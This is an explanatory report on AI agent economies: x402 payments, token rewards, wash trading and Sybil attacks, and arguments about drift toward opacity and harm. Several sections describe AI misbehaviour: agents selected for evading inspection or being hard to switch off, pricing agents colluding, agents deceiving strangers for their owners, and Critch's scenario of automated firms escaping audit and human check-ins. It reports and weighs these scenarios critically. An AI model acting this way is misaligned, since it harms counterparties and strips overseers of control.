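# Risks of agent economies drifting into opacity, fragmentation or harm without alignment: arguments and evidence

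## What an agent economy is and how tokens steer it

An agent economy is a set of linked markets in which AI agents buy from, sell to and negotiate with one another, with or without human involvement. An AI agent here means a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a general instruction, plans the steps and carries them out with little supervision. Agents mostly trade things that a computer can deliver, such as data, computing time or a finished analysis. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call this a "sandbox economy" and expect a vast one to form unplanned if current trends continue.

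Some agent markets run on a single company's platform, and that company can expel cheats and refund customers. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technology, covers markets in which no single platform controls a job from the search for a supplier to the payment. In these markets, the payment rules do much of what a manager would otherwise do, and researchers disagree about where those rules lead. They worry about drift, a change in how an economy works that no participant chose and that results from each one pursuing its own reward.

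Many designs for ownerless markets use a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers hold and update together so that none can rewrite it alone. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Agents have no legal identity, so they cannot hold assets or receive payments directly. A blockchain lets anyone take part without permission, settles payments without a trusted middleman and makes tiny payments between machines practical.

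### One purchase, from request to receipt

Suppose an agent compiling a market report needs a figure from a data provider that charges a tenth of a cent per request. The agent can pay through x402, which *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most widely deployed protocol for payments by agents. The name comes from 402 "Payment Required", a long-unused status code in HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages.

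The agent sends an ordinary web request, and the provider's server returns code 402 with a quote. According to Cloudflare's developer guide *x402*, the quote contains the price, the accepted token, the blockchain network and the seller's address. A token is a transferable digital unit recorded on a blockchain. Sellers can choose which tokens to accept. The most common is USDC, according to Coinbase's *How it works*. USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one US dollar.

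The agent then signs an authorisation for one transfer of the quoted amount to the quoted address. (Some sellers instead ask the buyer to authorise a maximum, then charge only for what it used.) The agent sends its request again with the signed authorisation attached. To sign, it uses the private key in its wallet, a secret number that produces signatures nobody else can forge. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) likens this key to a bearer asset, because whoever holds it controls the money.

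At this point the server can use a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The protocol's documentation, x402's *Facilitator*, gives the order of events. The facilitator checks that the signed payment matches the quote. If it does not match, the server sends code 402 again and does no work. If it does, the server prepares the data and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and waits for confirmation, and the server then releases the data with a receipt. The facilitator never holds the buyer's money, but it pays the "gas", the fee that a blockchain charges for recording a transaction, so the buyer pays only the price of the data.

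A smart contract makes the transfer. It is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it valid instructions. The one behind USDC checks the signature, lowers one balance and raises another. Once the network has confirmed the change, nobody can roll it back. The ledger shows the amount and the paying and receiving addresses, but not who controls them, and one operator may control many addresses on both sides of the trade.

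Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company where x402 began, has since handed the protocol over. On 14 July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the launch of an x402 Foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe, and described a standard that supports cards as well as stablecoins. This weakens Xu's case a little, because if agents can pay by card through the same exchange of messages, a blockchain is perhaps not the only way to let them trade.

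### Tokens as wages

A payment in USDC moves existing money from a buyer to a seller. Other tokens are used to reward behaviour that a network's designers want, and the reward need not come from a customer.

A network designed to produce good weather forecasts might have a contract that creates 100 new tokens a day, called emissions, as rewards. Validators, who check or score the work of others, rate the forecasts, and the contract divides the day's emissions in proportion to the ratings. Three forecasters with scores of 5, 3 and 2 receive 50, 30 and 20 tokens. Existing token holders, rather than buyers of forecasts, bear the cost through dilution. If 10,000 tokens existed that morning, someone with 1,000 of them owned 10 per cent of the supply and owns 9.9 per cent by the evening.

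The validators need a reason to score honestly, and networks usually provide one through stake, which means tokens that a participant locks up to gain influence or rewards, or as a deposit against misconduct. A validator with 200 tokens at stake might have twice the influence of one with 100. Bittensor, a network that pays for machine-learning work, also weights influence by stake. Slashing is the automatic confiscation of stake after the system detects misconduct, so it doesn't punish misconduct that the system misses. For example, a contract that slashes validators for straying far from the majority will catch a wild score but not a lazy validator who copies everyone else.

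Stake can also work as a bet. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of blockchain standards for agents, describes a network called Recall, where users stake tokens on agents that they expect to do well in contests. The contests rank agents by measures such as the Calmar ratio, which divides an investment's yearly return by its largest fall from a peak. The survey describes this ranking as impossible to game, which seems too generous. Unless the organisers can stop one person from entering twenty agents with opposite bets, one of those agents is likely to score well in a short contest by luck. The survey also cites a researcher named Mafrur, who is much more critical of AI tokens in general and found that most of them mainly serve speculation while the computing happens off the blockchain.

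### The gap between wanted, measured and paid

Any reward scheme involves something its designers want, something they measure as a sign of it, and something they pay for. Incentive misalignment is a gap between any two of these. The forecasting network's designers want accuracy, measure validators' opinions, and pay according to a formula that weights those opinions by wealth.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the reward that a designer specifies for an AI agent to a contract between two firms, because neither can cover every case in advance. An agent may therefore optimise its reward very well and still not do what its designer intended.

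Sun and colleagues find the same gap in the way agents pay one another for work. In their standard example, an agent commissions a job and puts the fee in escrow in a smart contract, which releases it once another agent has evaluated and approved the work. Every component can function as specified while the money goes to poor work, because the evaluator may approve on thin evidence, or the contract may not take account of good evidence that exists. Sun and colleagues checked twelve systems and standards for a limit on how often they accept work that fails the specification. None met that requirement in full, seven met part of it or met it under extra conditions, and five did not establish it. x402 is among the five, which is understandable because its designers built it to move money. So when the agent in the earlier example paid a tenth of a cent for a reply, nothing in the exchange tested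 whether the figure in the reply was correct.

Once participants notice such a gap, Goodhart's law tends to apply, and a measure that has become a target stops being a good measure. The number of x402 payments is an example. Promoters cite it as proof that agents have begun to trade, but people who pay themselves get their money back, and because the facilitator covers the gas, each extra payment costs them almost nothing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the count tracks the incentive to transact, and attribute most of it to traffic within linked groups of wallets.

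Wash trading is paying oneself or an accomplice to create the appearance of activity. In a more elaborate version, one wallet funds fifty others, they all buy from a single seller, and the seller returns the money to the first wallet. A Sybil attack is the broader tactic of posing as many participants to gain rewards, votes or reputation. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) includes a Sybil attack in a simulated used-car market. A dishonest seller runs several identities at once, and when bad reviews push one below a reputation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the seller replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8.

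Weighting votes by stake gives some protection against an attacker who creates many identities. 100 tokens split among ten identities carry the same weight as 100 tokens held by one, so the extra identities add no voting power. However, this weighting also gives wealthier participants more influence.

### Aligned agents and aligned markets

Individual alignment means that an agent does what the person or organization it acts for intends. Economic alignment, a term proposed by Karten and colleagues, means that the agents in a market together keep it stable and honest and serve the people it affects.

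Agents that set prices can each do their job and still leave their owners worse off. Suppose five shops each let an agent set their prices, every item costs the shop $1, and buyers take the cheapest offer they can see. If all five charge $2, an agent that drops to $1.90 wins its owner many extra sales. The other four agents then go to $1.80 to win buyers back, and the cuts continue. When Karten and colleagues simulated a market of this kind, the agents built on some models kept cutting until they were selling below cost and most of the shops had gone bankrupt.

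The last stage of the spiral does seem to come from bad individual alignment, since an agent that sells a $1 item for 90 cents has failed its own shop. But agents can also cause harm while serving their own sellers well. Hadfield and Koh review laboratory and field studies in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level, so each seller got the profits it wanted and buyers paid more.

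### Origin and permeability

When a market of agents goes wrong, who bears the loss depends on how that market is connected to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by origin (designed or spontaneous) and by permeability, which is how much the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. Both are matters of degree, but there are examples of each combination.

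*Agent Bazaar* is a designed and sealed economy. Its makers wrote the rules, and no one outside it loses money when its shops go bankrupt. Tomašev and colleagues propose supervised pilots of designed but permeable economies, such as a market in which agents run a university campus's energy grid, where a failure could leave real buildings without heat.

An agent economy that is both spontaneous and sealed is the hardest kind to find. Zhang and Shang (2026) describe the closest case in *AI Agent Economics*. They put groups of six agents in closed simulated worlds with paid tasks, living costs, elections and a way to transfer credit, and gave them no instructions about how to trade. The agents still made transfers and loans, and exchanged votes for access to work. In a comparison world with no paid work, they made no transfers. Because Zhang and Shang built the worlds, only the trading habits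 arose spontaneously.

Tomašev and colleagues regard the spontaneous and permeable combination, which needs no laboratory, as the default. In its pure form, they say, agents join the existing economy, as when two people's assistants bid against each other for the same holiday room. Trade over x402 is close to this combination because nobody designed the market, only the protocol it uses, and its stablecoins stand for ordinary dollars.

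Tomašev and colleagues most want people to control permeability, but they concede that no single actor can. If one exchange refuses to convert an agent currency into dollars, another may accept it. A completely sealed economy would be useless to the people outside it, so the practical choice is how much to let through and where.

### Signs of opacity, fragmentation and harm

Critics can easily apply "opacity", "fragmentation" and "harm" to whatever they dislike, so each term needs an observation that would count for it and one that would count against it.

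An agent economy is opaque if outsiders cannot tell who acts, who controls them, why they act, or whether a transaction is real. It can be opaque even with a public ledger. Anyone can see x402 payments, for example, but the payment records don't show who controls the agents. A fair test would give independent auditors the public records of transactions whose controllers the testers already know, then count the correct attributions. Many errors, or many transactions that no auditor can classify, would indicate opacity, while consistently correct answers across auditors would be evidence against it. Testing whether outsiders can tell why agents act is harder because, as Hadfield and Koh stress, current training methods leave agents' goals obscure. A reasonable substitute is to test whether outsiders can predict what the agents will do when a price or rule changes.

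Fragmentation means that the economy splits into parts that cannot trade, share reputation or follow common rules. Tomašev and colleagues speak of "walled gardens". An economy is fragmented to the extent that money, records and penalties do not carry over easily from one market to another. For example, an agent with a good record in one market might be unable to pay in another or be treated as a stranger there, while a proven cheat might arrive with a clean record. The number of standards is a poor measure of fragmentation. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two competing standards, but such competition is harmless if an agent can easily use both. Separate blockchains are more of a worry, because the bridges that carry tokens between them concentrate risk and attract thieves, as Algithami notes.

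A market can also avoid fragmenting because one participant owns most of it. This concentration is usually measured with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to nearly 1, when one holder has almost everything. If four people hold 1, 1, 2 and 6 tokens, the differences between the six possible pairs are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which add up to 16. Dividing 16 by the number of people times the total number of tokens (4 × 10 = 40) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.4. If one of the four held all ten tokens, the coefficient would be 30/40, or 0.75, and this maximum approaches 1 as the group grows.

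A blockchain ledger, though, lists wallets, not people. If the richest of the four spread her 6 tokens over six wallets, an outsider would count nine holders and calculate a Gini coefficient of 8/90, about 0.09, even though the distribution of wealth had not changed. Opacity can thus hide concentration, and a low Gini coefficient means little until someone has worked out who owns which wallets.

Harm is a loss that people would not have borne in a comparable market without the agents or under different rules, such as money lost to fraud, prices above the competitive level, or savings lost in a crash. The comparison is essential because human markets also produce these losses. Clearly higher losses than in the comparable market would be evidence of harm, while losses that are no higher, or that are outweighed by money saved elsewhere, would be evidence against it. A shop's bankruptcy in a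 simulation does not count as harm because no person bears the loss, though it may be a warning.

Based on the evidence so far, some researchers hold that agent economies left to optimise themselves will drift towards opacity, fragmentation and harm. Others think that well-designed markets and token rewards can keep agents aligned, and still others consider the agent economy too small and too human-run to judge. They disagree about whether well-behaved agents produce a well-behaved market and whether token rewards have achieved what their designers wanted. They also disagree about how transparent and how concentrated the deployed networks are, and how far trouble inside such a market could spread beyond it.

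## The case that unaligned agent economies drift towards harm

No single author makes the whole case. Tomašev and colleagues supply the claims about speed and control. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicts which kinds of agent will spread. The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines where a fully automated economy could end up in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Joined together, their claims run like this:

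1. Agents optimise local rewards. Each one pursues the goal that its owner or its market has set, and that goal rarely covers the health of the economy as a whole.
2. People copy and fund the agents that earn more, so the traits behind those earnings become more common, including traits that nobody asked for.
3. Transactions outrun human review.
4. No single actor controls permeability, so no one can seal the agent economy off from the human one.
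5. The default is therefore a spontaneous, permeable economy that nobody steers.

An economy can go unsteered and do little damage, as the market for second-hand furniture does. The argument that an unsteered agent economy would become harmful therefore depends mostly on the claim about copying and funding, because these determine what sort of agents fill the market.

Opacity would come from selection and speed. Agents that are hard to inspect will spread if they earn more, and records are little help when they pile up faster than anyone can read them. Fragmentation would come from local rewards and the lack of common control. A platform that collects a fee on every trade it hosts has a reason to keep agents there, and nobody can impose a shared standard on all platforms. Harm requires both selection for unscrupulous agents and permeability, which lets losses reach people.

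The argument is mainly a forecast. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) direct the safety proposals in *Distributional AGI Safety* at a future large-scale network of agents, not the present one. They expect the network to stay sparse while agents remain costly to deploy. If common standards cut that cost to almost nothing, the network's complexity could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards. They add that limited agents trading skills with one another might together acquire abilities that no developer had tested for, with no clear moment at which anyone would notice. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, recommends open standards to prevent fragmentation into walled gardens, but those same standards could bring on the growth that *Distributional AGI Safety* warns about.

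### Permeability as a collective action problem

Tomašev and colleagues see controlling permeability as a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off.

In a hypothetical market, ten exchanges could each earn $1 million a year in fees by opening a channel that converts an agent currency into dollars. Each open channel exposes every exchange to an expected loss of $200,000 a year from problems that spread through it. An exchange that opens a channel gains $800,000 a year after subtracting its own expected loss from that channel, so all ten open one. Each then collects $1 million in fees and expects to lose $2 million. They would all be better off if every channel were closed, but an exchange that closes alone gives up its fees and still expects to lose $1.8 million because of the other nine.

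Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of coordinating reinforces the default path. The "no single actor" premise is weaker than it sounds, though, because some actors may still be able to change that path. In the example, a regulator could keep every exchange closed by charging more than $800,000 a year for an open channel, if none of the exchanges could move abroad. Concentration would also help, because if most agents pay in one stablecoin, its issuer could act as a gatekeeper.

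### What speed takes away

Agents will almost certainly make trades faster than people can check them. Tomašev and colleagues expect real-time human oversight to be impossible in many cases, because an AI system can make thousands of decisions in an instant. Algithami adds that a hijacked agent could drain a wallet before anyone could step in.

Card networks also approve payments faster than any clerk could read them, and they control fraud by setting limits in advance and reversing bad charges later. Agents' owners can set spending limits too, which is the kind of guardrail Tomašev and colleagues want in place beforehand. Control is therefore still possible at high speed, but speed removes the chance to catch problems that nobody foresaw when setting the limits and, on a blockchain, the chance to reverse the payment.

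Speed also makes it harder to find out who was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "problem of many hands" in large networks of agents. Suppose an agent hires a second agent, which buys data from a third, and the customer loses money on the result. The fault might lie in a model, the data, someone's instructions or the way the agents interacted. If owners expect that nobody will trace a loss back to them, they have less reason to prevent it.

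### High-frequency negotiation and unequal agents

Tomašev and colleagues think that giving everyone an assistant that bargains for them would probably lead to "high-frequency negotiation", an idea modelled on high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. When two people's assistants want the same holiday room, one might give way in return for a payment in agent currency, then spend it on something its user cares about more. Users gain from such deals, and Tomašev and colleagues think it plausible that people will come to prefer faster and faster negotiation. They also offer a more favourable reading, in which the extra computing goes into working out what people want and finding terms they can accept.

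The bargaining will probably be unequal. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary work by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable assistants won better deals for their users. Even a small advantage adds up when an assistant makes many deals. An extra 10 cents per deal, at 200 deals a day, comes to $7,300 a year, which the user can spend on a still better assistant. Tomašev and colleagues fear that this loop between wealth and capability would entrench privilege.

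The comparison with share trading doesn't fit every market. Speed is so valuable there partly because stock exchanges usually fill orders at the same price in the order they arrive, so a trader who is a fraction of a second late can lose the whole deal. A hotel has no reason to run its bookings like that. Once two assistants have found terms that suit both users, another thousand rounds of negotiation gain nothing. The comparison fits blockchains better. Anyone can see pending transactions on a public blockchain, as Algithami explains, so a fast trader can spot a large purchase, buy first and sell to the original buyer at a higher price.

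Bargaining could go wrong even between equally capable agents. Hadfield and Koh note that owners may be able to choose their agents' preferences almost freely, and that the agent less desperate for a deal usually gets better terms. Suppose a seller would accept $60 for an item and a buyer would pay up to $100. The seller tells his agent to refuse anything below $90, and the buyer tells hers to refuse anything above $70. No sale takes place, and $40 of possible gain is lost. Hadfield and Koh call this a possible "race to the bottom". It supports the premise about local rewards, because the loss occurs even though both agents follow orders.

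### The production web

Critch describes a scenario in which competition among automated companies leads to harm. Developers release software that can manage a business. Companies that adopt it make faster decisions, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, forming what he calls a production web. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can then no longer trace their transactions. People receive plentiful cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

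He then varies the roles in the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate as well, and regulators demand detailed reports on spending, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. The version closest to today's token schemes begins with a fictional company called CoinMart, which issues a currency called GasCoin and wants many transactions to raise the currency's value. It gives away bargaining software for decentralised autonomous organisations, which use smart contracts in place of managers. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company.

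All the versions end in human extinction. Critch calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if the people at the front change or somebody wanders off. Similarly, competitive pressure drives the production web towards the same outcome, so replacing one company or aligning one system would not change the result much. Critch wants people to reduce that pressure as well as work on aligning each agent.

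Several stories by one author with the same ending cannot show that the process is robust in the real world. The stories also don't isolate the effect of competition, because the software may be misaligned with its owners. The companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" shaped by early business practice. A well-aligned program would presumably warn its board that the company was helping to ruin the water supply. Defenders can answer that the board would have told the program to stop checking in, because check-ins slow a company down and its rivals had dropped them. This is a better argument than the extinction story, since it requires only that the boards would all prefer a slower race but cannot agree on one.

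Critch also concedes that companies do not always race to the bottom. He cites policy research that found historical examples of races to the top and to the middle, and he expects competition to work differently across industries.

### Which agents spread

Hendrycks tries to explain why the pressure would push in a bad direction. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Agents vary because users give them different goals and side-constraints (limits on how an agent may pursue its goal). Later agents resemble earlier ones because developers copy and adapt whatever works. Cheaper or more accurate agents spread faster because they win more users.

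Bad traits can spread in the same way. Some companies will tell an agent never to break the law, while others will tell it to avoid getting caught, or to take the risk "if the fines do not exceed the profits". An agent under the looser rule has all the law-abiding agent's options and a few more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better overall. He also expects agents to spread if they merely appear useful to their owners or are inconvenient to switch off. He calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help an agent spread, often at others' expense, whatever its intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, links selection to opacity by applying the label to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors.

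A simple example shows how fast selection could work. An agent is legible if outsiders can check what it did and for whom, and opaque if they can't. Legible agents start with 90 per cent of a market's capital and opaque ones with 10 per cent, and all of them reinvest what they earn. For simplicity, the example assumes that legible agents break even and opaque ones earn 3 per cent per round.

The ratio of opaque to legible capital starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.03 each round. The two are equal when 1.03ⁿ = 9, which gives n = ln 9 / ln 1.03 ≈ 74.3, or about 75 rounds. After 150 rounds the ratio has grown 84-fold, and the legible agents hold only about 10 per cent of the total capital.

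If p is the opaque share, each round adds 0.03p(1 − p)/(1 + 0.03p) to it. The first round raises the share by about a quarter of a percentage point, which an observer could easily mistake for noise. When the share is near half, it grows by about three-quarters of a point per round. Hendrycks stresses that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, so the length of a round also matters. 75 rounds could take 75 years or 75 days.

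Now suppose that inspectors catch one opaque agent in ten each round and confiscate 30 per cent of the capital with which it began the round. The expected penalty is 3 per cent, which cancels the advantage, and the shares stay at 90 and 10. It makes no difference to the sum whether a regulator takes the money or a smart contract slashes a stake. Small changes in the penalty have large effects over time:

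| Expected penalty per round | Legible share after 75 rounds | Legible share after 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 2% | 81% | 67% |
| 3% | 90% | 90% |
| 4% | 95% | 98% |

So selection favours opaque agents only if enforcement is weak, and the claim that agent economies drift towards opacity depends largely on that condition. Defenders of the claim fairly reply that agents that are hard to inspect are also hard to catch. If opacity cuts the chance of detection from one in ten to one in twenty, the expected penalty falls to 1.5 per cent and the opaque agents reach parity after about 148 rounds.

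### Whether opacity pays

The 3 per cent advantage in the calculation is an assumption, but the argument depends on something like it being true. Hendrycks's evidence comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It soon became strong enough to beat Deep Blue easily, and the same algorithm could learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because they wanted the performance.

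That history concerns the inner workings of models, and an agent economy can be transparent even if the models in it are not. An accountant's clients can check her books without being able to inspect her brain. Likewise, an agent can have a registered owner and complete records even if nobody understands the model it is built on. And if competing agents all run on similar models, the opacity of those models gives no agent an advantage over the others.

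Hiding who is acting, and for whom, benefits an agent that is evading a rule or escaping a bad reputation. Concealment can also benefit honest agents. If an agent reveals its plans on a public blockchain, others can trade ahead of it, and if it reveals its user's budget, sellers can charge more. Opacity therefore seems likely to give some advantage even in a market without criminals.

However, honest agents may not need to hide from everyone. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, an agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its total budget. If such proofs were easy to produce and widely used, honest agents would have much less reason to be opaque, and agents that still refused to show anything would look more suspicious.

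### Whether buyers choose agents they can check

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the main reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to domestication. Farmers bred the docile cattle instead of leaving selection to survival in the wild. People who choose agents can likewise select for obedience, even in a ruthless market, so competition need not favour selfishness. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry also criticises instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things like power. He thinks it rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related. The drift argument does not depend on that idea, because selection can occur without any agent wanting power.

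One of Hendrycks's own examples supports the domestication view, because in it users' choices rewarded the safer product. He describes the rise and fall of web browsers as evolution outside biology, and says people abandoned Internet Explorer partly because it had a reputation for being unstable and vulnerable to security threats.

Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that he would be right to worry if superintelligent AIs came to reproduce on their own and compete without human direction. The question for an agent economy is how much of the choosing people will keep doing. When an agent picks its own suppliers in a market where other agents write the reviews, selection is some way from domestication, in which people choose which animals breed.

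Buyers select agents only for traits they can see, as breeders do with animals. People bred bulldogs for flat faces, and many of the dogs struggle to breathe. Buyers will pay for agents they can inspect when inspection protects them, for example by letting a company check that its purchasing agent isn't taking bribes from suppliers. They have much less reason to pay for this when the agent harms strangers. If an agent gets its owner a lower price by deceiving someone else, the owner may prefer not to know how it got that price.

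Even buyers who want safe agents may be unable to pick them out. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing agent economies, identifies adverse selection driven by safety costs as an unsolved problem. Suppose a safe agent costs $10 per job to run and is worth $12 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs $5 and is worth $6. Half the agents are of each kind, and buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay no more than the average value of $9. The safe agents can't cover their costs and leave the market, so only the unsafe ones remain. A trustworthy certificate that cost less than $2 per job would keep the safe agents in business. Buyers' demand for legible agents can therefore stop the drift towards harm, but only once certification is cheap enough.

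### Drift and ordinary market failure

Economists already have names for most of these problems. Losses that fall on strangers are externalities, the departure of the safe agents is adverse selection, and the ten exchanges face a collective action problem. A sceptic can fairly ask what the concept of "drift" adds. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, comes close to this scepticism. Writing as tkgilbert, he argued that the structure of a market explains such failures better than the conduct of particular firms. He would ask whether there are monopolies and unions, what role regulation plays, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

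Defenders of the argument can accept all of this. Hendrycks, for example, compares evolutionary pressure to fraud and monopoly, and says that both markets and evolution need oversight. The case for treating agent economies separately is that the usual remedies depend on institutions that don't yet exist for agents. A lawsuit needs a defendant, and a regulator needs records that the regulated party can't erase. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents lack identity and registration systems and might be able to falsify their own records. They also warn that holding a registered person liable for everything an agent does would strain legal principles, since the law seldom holds people liable for what they couldn't foresee or avoid.

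But people can create the missing institutions. Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity is also a legal construct, and that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects partly to collect taxes. People can register agents too, and the drift argument gives little reason to think they won't, beyond the difficulty of getting many countries to do it at once.

"Drift" does add a claim about order and timing, because one failure can weaken the remedy for another. In the market described earlier, opaque agents hold 10 per cent of the capital and earn 3 per cent per round. If inspectors can confiscate capital worth only 0.4 per cent of the whole market each round, the opaque agents lose 4 per cent of their capital and their share shrinks. But if a sudden influx raises their share to 20 per cent, the same inspectors can take only 2 per cent of their capital, and the share grows. The tipping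 point is a share of about 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, inspectors would need 50 per cent more capacity just to stop the share from growing.

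## The case that markets and tokens can keep agents in line

The drift argument is much weaker where enforcement is strong. Supporters of decentralised markets think that prices can coordinate agents without a manager, an idea older than blockchains, and that software can do much of the enforcing by holding deposits and confiscating them from cheats.

### Prices without a planner

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler made this case in *Markets and Computation* (1988). They proposed "agoric" systems, from the Greek word for marketplace, in which programs buy processor time, storage and services from one another. Owners charge programs for using their machines, the programs pass the cost on to whomever they serve, and the final user pays for everything.

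The argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The knowledge needed to run a large system is spread among thousands of people, and no planner could collect it all. A price condenses it into one number. Suppose an agent sells summaries for 5 cents each and spends 3 cents of processor time on each one. A hospital then needs the same machines urgently and bids the cost of that processor time up to 6 cents. The agent would now lose a cent on every summary, so it stops working and the hospital gets the machines. The agent doesn't need to know about the hospital as long as it follows a simple rule, which is to sell only for more than its inputs cost.

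Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, applied the idea to two jobs that operating systems usually do by central rule, proposing an auction for processor time and negotiations over storage. The negotiations can remove data that no single owner would recognise as obsolete, such as two files on different people's machines, each kept only because the other refers to it. Once storage costs money, nobody other than the two owners has a reason to pay to keep the files.

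Tomašev and colleagues give a more recent example, in which one agent offers to pay a nearby robot for a task. The robot can buy information from another agent about where other robots are, which helps it judge whether the price is fair and whether a better job is available. None of them sees the whole network. Although Tomašev and colleagues warn about drift, they object only to markets that nobody has designed, and they want designed markets to be part of the remedy. They propose auctions to share out resources fairly and "mission economies", which would direct large amounts of computing towards a social goal.

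The 1988 argument has a large gap when applied to today's agents. *Markets and Computation* notes that activity inside a computer system need not cause pollution or affect anyone who hasn't agreed to it. This assumption rules out externalities, which cause much of the harm in the drift argument. It is fair for programs bidding for memory in a sealed system, but not for agents that spend dollars and deal with strangers. If a 5-cent summary defames someone, the price doesn't include that person's loss.

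Miller and Drexler didn't want markets everywhere, either. Advertising, negotiation and accounting all add overhead, so small programs would often do better grouped into "firms" with simple internal rules. They expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". This mix seems sensible for an agent economy too, and it leaves room for companies and regulators.

### Rules that agents can take literally

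Miller and Drexler also saw an advantage in computer markets over human ones, because software can make some violations impossible, while a legal system can only penalise people who break its rules. For example, an employer who tells a buyer not to spend more than $100 could enforce that limit with a smart contract that releases no more than that amount.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies fit together, argues that human contracts leave a lot to unwritten rules, not all of which AI agents follow or may ever follow. A lawyer, for example, doesn't need to be told that invented citations will ruin a good case. When a human contract is unclear, a court or a platform can step in. The survey adds that agents respond less than people do to legal and reputational threats.

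The designers of blockchain protocols faced a similar problem, because they wanted strangers to trade with as little help from courts and platforms as possible. They used cryptography to make some misconduct impossible and financial penalties to make other misconduct too expensive. Allen and colleagues conclude that AI agents and decentralised protocols both benefit from precise rules that everyone takes literally, provided the rules produce good outcomes when each participant pursues its own objective.

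That proviso is hard to meet. Hadfield and Koh's point that no contract covers every case applies to smart contracts as well, and an agent looking for loopholes would benefit from a literal reading. A smart contract that pays for "500 words within a minute" will pay for 500 words of nonsense, while a court would probably side with the buyer. Literal rules work best when code can express the whole requirement, as with a spending limit or a deadline, and work badly for requirements like the quality of a medical summary. Language models learn many unwritten norms from human writing, so they are better than a smart contract at working out what a vague instruction means.

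Allen and colleagues concede that decentralisation "does not inherently strengthen" today's main defences, which are training that shapes a model's behaviour and guardrails that restrict it while it runs. They say people have so far mostly used decentralisation to manage payments between agents. The concession is more credible because it goes against their interests. Industry partners helped fund the survey, and one of its editors is chief scientist at the blockchain company Chainlink Labs. The remaining argument is that financial penalties could add another layer of defence.

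### How large a stake must be

Slashing is the most common penalty of this kind, and simple algebra shows when it should work. A cheat gains g if nobody detects it and loses its stake S if somebody does. If the probability of detection is q, the cheat can expect to make (1 − q)g − qS compared with staying honest. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for catching false reports in supply chains, uses the same formula. Cheating loses money on average when qS is greater than (1 − q)g, or in other words when

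S > g(1 − q)/q.

If an agent can gain $10 by cheating and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, its stake must exceed $190 (10 × 0.95/0.05) to deter it. At a 50 per cent chance, a stake over $10 is enough.

The formula assumes that a cheat who is caught also gives up the $10. Since blockchain payments are final, the cheat may well keep it. The expected profit is then g − qS, and the stake must exceed g/q, which is $10 more than the formula requires, whatever the value of q. *ECO/CPO-DAG* recommends this stricter condition for networks that can't recover the gain.

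| Chance of detection | Stake must exceed, if the cheat forfeits the $10 | Stake must exceed, if the cheat keeps the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $190 | $200 |
| 20% | $40 | $50 |
| 50% | $10 | $20 |
| 90% | $1.11 | $11.11 |

Both conditions assume that cheating is a one-off bet by an agent that is indifferent to risk. An agent is easier to deter if it dislikes risk or hopes to keep working in the network, and harder if it can use a false record to win later business.

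Honest agents sometimes fail checks too, so deterrence depends on how much more often cheating agents fail them. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) divides the gain from cheating by this kind of detection gap and looks for the situation with the highest ratio, where cheating is hardest to deter. For example, a $10 fraud that raises the chance of failing a check by 50 percentage points has a ratio of 20. Skimming $2 in a way that raises the chance by only one point has a ratio of 200, so deterring it requires a larger stake even though the theft is smaller.

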